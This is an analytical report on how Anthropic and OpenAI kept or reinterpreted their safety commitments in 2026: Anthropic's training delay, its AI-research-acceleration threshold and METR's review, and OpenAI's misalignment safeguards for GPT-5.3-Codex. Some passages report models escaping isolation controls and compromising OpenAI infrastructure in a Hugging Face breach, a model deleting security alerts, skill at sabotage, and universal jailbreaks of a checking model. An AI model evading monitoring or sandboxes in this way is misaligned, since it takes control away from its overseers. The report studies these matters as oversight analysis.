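Missing a Roadmap goal does not delay a model. Karnofsky reports that staff debated whether this would make the Roadmap weaker than the old commitments. He is fairly optimistic, because he thinks the old policy got results mainly through its public goals, as with the classifiers, and much less through the threat of halting training. A missed goal would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. That makes the Roadmap a soft commitment in the economists' sense, with some penalties for individual employees.

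The Roadmap's early record is good but not very informative. On 2 April 2026, just over five weeks after the first Roadmap appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals. It had launched the moonshot projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the moonshot goal with more detailed ones for the projects now under way. Anthropic's log of policy updates recorded no missed goals up to 26 May.

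The two completed goals were easier to meet than the others. A company can launch a research project in weeks, but the policy also plans for Anthropic to complete such projects by the time its models can greatly accelerate research, which is much harder. Outsiders can't read the internal report. A working system should replace a finished goal with more specific ones, so there is no reason to object to that change. A better test would be a hard goal, such as beating the bug bounty, that comes due when the same engineers are needed for a launch.

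### The delay of November 2026

In the same 2 April update, Anthropic said it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. This was not a substantive change, as the company itself said. In November, Anthropic chose to pause development.

Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a large amount of data. The company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay.

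Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the company's measures as voluntary.

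Anthropic's reasoning in November, that training should wait because safeguards were not good enough for the next model, resembles the promise it had deleted in February. The two differ in who can hold the company to them. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if it fell short of a published standard. In November, Anthropic chose the standard itself and judged that it fell short, and it will decide when it has done enough. The passage announcing the delay contains no test that security or alignment must pass before training starts.

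Amodei restated a promise to stop in a much weaker form. He writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". The 2023 promise applied if certain safeguards were missing, which an outsider could at least partly check, whereas this one depends on a change in what the company believes.

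The delay is also in tension with Anthropic's argument in February that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. This time Anthropic slowed down by itself, even though Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and called six weeks "very substantial". The two positions are compatible if the danger of falling behind depends on how long a company waits. In that case, though, the argument against an open-ended pause did not count against promising a short one.

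It is uncertain whether the delay cost Anthropic much. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November and rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors apparently did not expect a serious loss, though other news may also have affected the price that day. Anthropic was also under pressure from former supporters. Several safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Any of this could have encouraged Anthropic to show restraint publicly.

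A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another pointed to the transfer of researchers as evidence of real sacrifice, and a third thought that an employee would expose a sham. The transfers make a pure publicity exercise less likely, since a developer gives up a lot by moving senior people off the teams that build models.

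Even a sincere delay may do little to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the 14-day wait would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run waits, and that the model behind the estimate probably understates the effect slightly. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. All these estimates are highly uncertain.

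The estimate measures how much time the world gains, but Anthropic said the delay was meant to make its weights harder to steal and its next model better behaved. Six weeks of concentrated work could help with both even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. If the work is unfinished by then and a competitor has just released a stronger model, Anthropic will have to choose whether to extend the delay or end it, a decision its old promise was supposed to settle in advance.

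## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, three weeks before it announced the pretraining delay, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August it had said publicly that it had not met the threshold. In between, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, so outsiders can compare what Anthropic published with what an independent evaluator saw. The case is also an early test of Karnofsky's argument for version 3.0 of the policy, that a company will be more willing to report that it has crossed a threshold if the finding doesn't oblige it to pause.

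### Why the pace of research has a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research concerns how fast models improve, whereas most capability thresholds concern what somebody could do with a model, such as build a weapon. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, each generation can speed up work on the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Dangerous abilities that a company expected to have years to prepare for might then arrive in months, while its tests and safeguards take as long as before.

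When Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024, it said AI-accelerated progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It also saw the threshold as an early warning that AI might soon automate research in other fields. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists energy, robotics and weapons development as fields in which sudden progress could upset the balance of power between countries. For now the company assesses only AI research, where it thinks models are strongest and progress is easiest to measure.

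### How the definition changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no threshold for AI-accelerated research. The nearest equivalent was a threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate without human help. In 2024, Anthropic reduced that threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. In March 2025, it split the new research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one by fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one by dramatically accelerating AI progress.

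Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy in February 2026, and Anthropic reworded the research threshold five weeks later, describing some of the changes as substantive. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold was met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI was dramatically accelerating progress. Neither condition corresponds to the entry-level threshold of 2025, which models would have reached much sooner. Anthropic says in the policy that adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements "may be sensible", but it has not done so.

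In July 2026, version 3.4 changed the definition of dramatic acceleration.

| Condition | April 2026 (version 3.1) | July 2026 (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Anthropic observes or expects double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI | Double that rate, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help |
| Cause | Automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | Unchanged |
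| Outlook | Continuing the trend could lead to even greater acceleration | Continuing the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

Both July changes made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose models once improved ninefold a year, but easy discoveries have run out and they would now improve only threefold without AI's help. If AI restores the ninefold rate, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, because two years of threefold improvement make a ninefold improvement. The April wording could cover that case, but the July wording does not, because progress is no faster than it was before the easy discoveries ran out.

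Anthropic explained that it did not want the threshold to cover cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown and progress may continue at the same pace. That is fair for a threshold meant to catch runaway improvement. The historical rate is also easier to check than a guess about what would have happened without AI. But a company whose research depends that heavily on AI may already be losing track of how its models are built, even if they are improving no faster than before.

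The change took effect one week before the date on which the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models. It probably did not determine the result, because Anthropic said in August that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even compared with working without AI.

### What doubled progress means

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In the policy's example, developers each year use three times as much computing power and need only a third as much of it to get the same result, because their algorithms improve. Together these produce a ninefold gain each year. Gains multiply from one year to the next, so two years of progress is an 81-fold gain, not 18-fold.

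The last row of this table extends the example to a company whose computing power grows no faster than usual.

| | Gain from more computing | Gain from better algorithms | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary year | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Two ordinary years | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| One year at double the rate, with ordinary growth in computing | 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold |

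In that last case, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of progress overall.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' work would have to speed up by even more. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. She assumes that finding better algorithms depends about equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In her simple model, if experimental computing grows as before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she estimates that labour would have to speed up perhaps tenfold, a figure she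 calls very uncertain.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. In Cotra's model, doubling productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 40%. If algorithms provide half of all progress, as in Anthropic's example, that would raise the overall pace by about 20%.

### The findings of February and August

In February, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a research threshold. It also argued in that month's Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model.

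METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its answer choices were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it, which is how Anthropic met the threshold six months later.

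Anthropic published its next Risk Report in mid-August, covering its models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and it did not consider the threshold met. It was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had other causes, though it thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining that pace. The report also covered Model 2, an unreleased model that appeared to be stronger than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

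METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was an acceleration just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

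In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

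The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. In the policy's example, a year of ninefold progress would become 76-fold at 1.97 times the ordinary rate and 81-fold at exactly twice the ordinary rate, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. The threshold was meant as an early warning, so readers needed to know that Anthropic might already have crossed it.

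Under the older policy, doubt about Claude Opus 4 was enough to require stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 counts the threshold as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so the company could acknowledge privately that it might have crossed the threshold and still publish a finding that it had not.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR published its review on 5 November, alongside its broader *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements, computing and headcount figures, and forecasts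 for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor received access to them. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

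The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

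The estimate also depends on which models METR included, and it fell to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Including unreleased models raised the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos model and otherwise steady progress. That explanation no longer fits once the newer internal models are included.

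METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight, although it is close to the speed-up that Cotra's model requires.

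The July wording requires double the fastest sustained rate of progress that Anthropic had previously seen, over at least three generations of models. Even a confident finding that progress had doubled since 2025 would therefore not have settled whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Anthropic may have been progressing relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it should. Cotra nevertheless concluded from the policy and METR's findings that the company had already crossed the threshold.

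Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

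Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied in a social media post that he agreed with much of METR's conclusions. Brinsa reports that McCandlish thought AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found the effect hard to quantify. He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

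His argument has some force, since a public guide to faster AI research could increase the danger the threshold is meant to address. Withholding such a guide also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, and the public can't tell which redactions served which purpose. METR could at least disclose that it was relying on redacted evidence, and it had sole control over its methods and conclusions. It had worked under stricter terms in an October review of a different part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change.

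### The November determination

Anthropic changed its public position in the documents for its share offering, where misstatements can bring legal liability. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models.

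In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also said the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

These statements can all be true. Research may have sped up between July and November, and a company can expect its progress to double before any existing model has doubled it. The policy covers acceleration that Anthropic observes *or expects*, which is sensible for an early warning because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished.

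But the policy already included the wording about expectations in August, so Anthropic should have been considering its forecasts then too. It has not explained what changed. In the November filing, it did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. Anthropic also stopped METR from describing some evidence, including forecasts for future models, so readers have little way to assess the grounds for the result.

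The determination somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument. A company trying to avoid an awkward finding could have waited for acceleration to appear in its results, and nobody outside could have proved it wrong. Anthropic instead made the finding based on what it expected, at a time when the finding no longer obliged it to pause. But it had other reasons to be candid. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, and investors were about to buy shares based on the filing. Anthropic also drew little attention to the finding. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

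### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold triggered few obligations. The policy lists Anthropic's plans for AI-accelerated research, including systematic assessments of its models' alignment and Risk Reports subject to external review. According to a footnote, the list summarizes commitments made elsewhere and adds no new ones. Most of the items, such as the "moonshot" security projects, are non-binding Roadmap goals, and Anthropic does not say it must finish them before training or releasing another model.

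Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither the most capable governments nor the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, could use its models or steal their weights to cause a catastrophe. Because AI systems may by then produce much of the research behind a risk assessment, the developer should also consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

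Two firmer obligations depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, one it concludes has crossed the research threshold. One is external review, which is compulsory when a Risk Report covers such a model and redactions prevent outsiders from judging the conclusions. A reviewer must then receive each section of the report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be approved by the Trust. It has to assess both the reasoning and the redactions, and may publish criticism as long as it discloses nothing confidential. Anthropic would not have the kind of veto it held in October.

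METR's November review did not have to meet these rules, because in August Anthropic had not concluded that any model had crossed the threshold. The company accepted more scrutiny than its policy required. But the review appeared almost three months after the report, when Anthropic was about to change the finding.

The other obligation, a duty to delay, applies if Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A similar duty applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a convincing case for its safety. Anthropic must then match their protections and delay its own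 work until it does.

These duties come closest to the old promise to pause, but they would rarely apply. Amodei says American companies are usually no more than a few months apart. Anthropic also seldom has clear evidence of what its rivals are about to develop, and it has no duty to delay in doubtful cases.

It is also unclear from the November statements whether either obligation could have begun. Anthropic says the company has met the threshold but Mythos 5.2 has not, and it has not identified any other model as highly capable. On a narrow reading, Anthropic does not yet have a highly capable model, so the compulsory review does not apply. On a broader reading, Anthropic's determination, which was based on future models, suggests that it will "imminently develop" one, which is enough for the first part of the duty to delay. When it disclosed the determination, Anthropic said only that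 it was evaluating the implications and would publish more.

By early December, Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run and promised to wait 14 days before using new frontier models in its own research. The threshold did not automatically require either measure, though the second bears directly on AI-accelerated research. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic describes any model in that report as highly capable and redacts as much as it did from METR's assessment, it will have to submit the report to the full external review for the first time.

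## OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic mostly dealt with inconvenient commitments by amending them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it instead left its Preparedness Framework unchanged and said in the model's system card that one requirement was narrower than it might appear. Critics said that OpenAI had broken its own policy and therefore California law, which now required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

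### What a High rating requires

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks abilities that could contribute to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model rates High if it would significantly increase an existing danger of this kind, and Critical if it would create a new one. In cybersecurity, a High model removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks. It might automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically.

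The required safeguards depend on the field. Safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop the model itself from doing harm, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

| Field rated High | Protection against theft | Protection against misuse | Protection against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required for external release | Not listed |
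| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external release | Required for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI singled out cybersecurity because a model that is good at hacking might defeat the company's own controls, such as monitoring software and the isolated environments (sandboxes) in which models run.

A rating begins with automated tests, whose results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. For a model rated High, staff also write a Safeguards Report explaining how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent it and how well those protections work. The group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and may do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision.

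OpenAI's decisions about its safeguards do not require outside agreement. Its 2023 framework promised that independent third parties would audit its results, but the 2025 version provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. Zach Stein-Perlman compared the two versions in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) and called this change weaker but more honest, because he thought OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. The staff who do the underlying work may also have changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

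### The adjustment clause

Like Anthropic, OpenAI gave itself an escape clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

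These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause. Fortune (2025) still reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". Stein-Perlman liked OpenAI's clause, partly because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but he did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. A competitor's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's own release look acceptable in an ordinary review, where OpenAI has no duty to announce an adjustment.

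OpenAI did not use the clause to justify releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued that the safeguards in dispute had never been required.

### The February release

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI was more cautious in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), writing that it had no definitive evidence of a High capability but was treating the model as High because it could not rule that out.

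GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks. It improved most on the simulated networks, where a model has to plan and complete a whole attack, solving 80% of the scenarios compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considered passing all three benchmarks necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target.

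To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests and had a second model check conversations about cybersecurity. It also tracked suspicious accounts and asked people who often used the riskier abilities to verify their identity. These measures inconvenienced legitimate users. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second model caught 89% of problematic answers, but only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were problematic.

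In 1,375 hours of attacks on the checking model, testers found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours, which succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided that these results should not block the release because attackers would still face account monitoring and the company could fix jailbreaks as they were found. The Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

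OpenAI wrote no equivalent report for misalignment. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the system reviewed a model's actions only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". In a note at the end of the same passage, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant that a High cybersecurity model needs these safeguards only if it is also capable of long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

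### Two readings of the same row

The dispute concerns the cybersecurity row of a table in the framework, which has separate columns for risk and safeguards. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI relies on wording in the risk column, where it warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring might leave the company unable to manage any other risk.

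OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework requires staff to choose safeguards based on how the associated risk could arise. If the risk arises only in models that can act alone for long periods, other models don't need protection against it. Stein-Perlman, a harsh critic of OpenAI with no reason to make excuses for it, saw room for this reading ten months before the release. He wrote that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that long-range autonomy might also be necessary and that "it's not clear".

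The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, reads the safeguards column literally. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the group, Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Calling it unambiguous goes too far, given Stein-Perlman's footnote, but two other passages make the literal reading the better one.

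One passage lists five arguments that OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. The first is that the model can't act autonomously, with a test of long-range autonomy as suggested evidence. If only models with long-range autonomy needed the safeguards, hardly any model that needed them could use this argument. This counts against Stein-Perlman's interpretation of the item as a hint that autonomy might be what triggers the safeguard requirement.

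The other passage is a separate entry on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI was still researching and had not made a tracked field. As a "potential response", OpenAI says it will require a misalignment safeguards report for any model rated High in a tracked field. This most naturally means any model that has both long-range autonomy and a High rating. That already covers models with long-range autonomy that are rated High in cybersecurity, so on OpenAI's reading the requirement in the cybersecurity row adds very little. On the critics' reading, that row extends the protection to High cybersecurity models whose autonomy is low or unknown.

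Under both readings, OpenAI could go ahead with a model that was unable to act alone for long. The critics' reading required OpenAI to write a report with evidence that the model lacked this ability, but on OpenAI's own reading, it had to write one only if it found that the model had the ability. The difference mattered because OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark.

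OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the capability. For autonomy, it said it did "not yet have evidence" of the capability and treated the model as lacking it. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy too, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading.

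The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. It completed none of the multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular tested under realistic constraints, and it failed OpenAI's hardest simulated networks. But OpenAI wrote that the model's success on other networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours.

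In one simulated network, the model set off alarms, found a key left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. It was playing an attacker, so this was not misalignment. But the disputed safeguards exist because a model with such skills could use them against OpenAI's own monitoring.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model had low rates of covert behaviour but, when told to sabotage AI research, was better at it than any model Apollo had tested before. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was such an argument, although OpenAI also cited its internal monitoring as a sign that the model was seldom misaligned.

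Under this report's labels, OpenAI reinterpreted its commitment. It published the new interpretation, admitted the gap in its monitoring and promised clearer wording, which made it more open than a company that reinterprets a commitment silently. But readers learned of the interpretation only on the day of the release, so outsiders could not object beforehand. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release, which under the framework's own rules would have required only an internal recommendation and a decision by OpenAI's leadership.

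### The legal allegation

Within a week, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

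OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing and governance process. The spokesperson also said it had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release".

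California's Attorney General enforces the law. A representative said the office was committed to enforcing it but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

Gallagher contrasts two statements in the system card. In the introduction, OpenAI says it is "activating the associated safeguards" for a High rating, but much later it concedes that its internal monitoring would not satisfy a Safeguards Report. The statements are consistent on OpenAI's interpretation, under which the only safeguards associated with this model's rating were those against misuse and theft. A reader who knew only the framework's safeguards column would have thought the introduction referred to more safeguards than these.

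### What OpenAI did afterwards

In February, OpenAI promised to state its meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. In August it was still preparing the next version. By then, its models had done what the disputed requirement was meant to guard against. In the July breach of Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one.

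The breach involved later models running with reduced safeguards in a test, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous in everyday internal use. But it does show that the risk became real within six months of OpenAI's decision not to write a report on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a second problem the same month. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. These missed failures are a reason to doubt how much its substitute tests could have established about autonomy in February.

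OpenAI then strengthened its internal controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and tool use. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI halts the process that caused it. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also listed safeguards that block actions, whereas the monitoring the company described in February only reviewed actions afterwards.

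The framework's wording probably had little to do with this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the added urgency to the Hugging Face breach, signs that Astra might be Critical, and rapid progress in the company's research. Some of the work may have begun earlier, since OpenAI said in February that it was accelerating work on internal safeguards. But OpenAI believed the commitment did not apply, so the commitment is unlikely to have driven that work.

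While Astra was delayed, OpenAI tested protections against "unauthorized model actions" as well as misuse. It therefore gave Astra a kind of protection it had not considered necessary for GPT-5.3-Codex. This does not show how OpenAI now interprets the High requirement, because the framework separately requires safeguards during a Critical model's development.

The framework was stricter than that about Critical models. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for the Critical level. It specified none in the 2025 version and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in August, it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model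 citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI may have regarded its new controls as the missing standard, in which case it had no duty to halt, but outsiders could not check this against the 2025 text.

On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called its proposals initial guidelines and expected them to change. But they go further than the requirement it had narrowed in February, because they would require documentation even if the model could not act alone for long periods.

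## Google, xAI and OpenAI on which releases the rules cover

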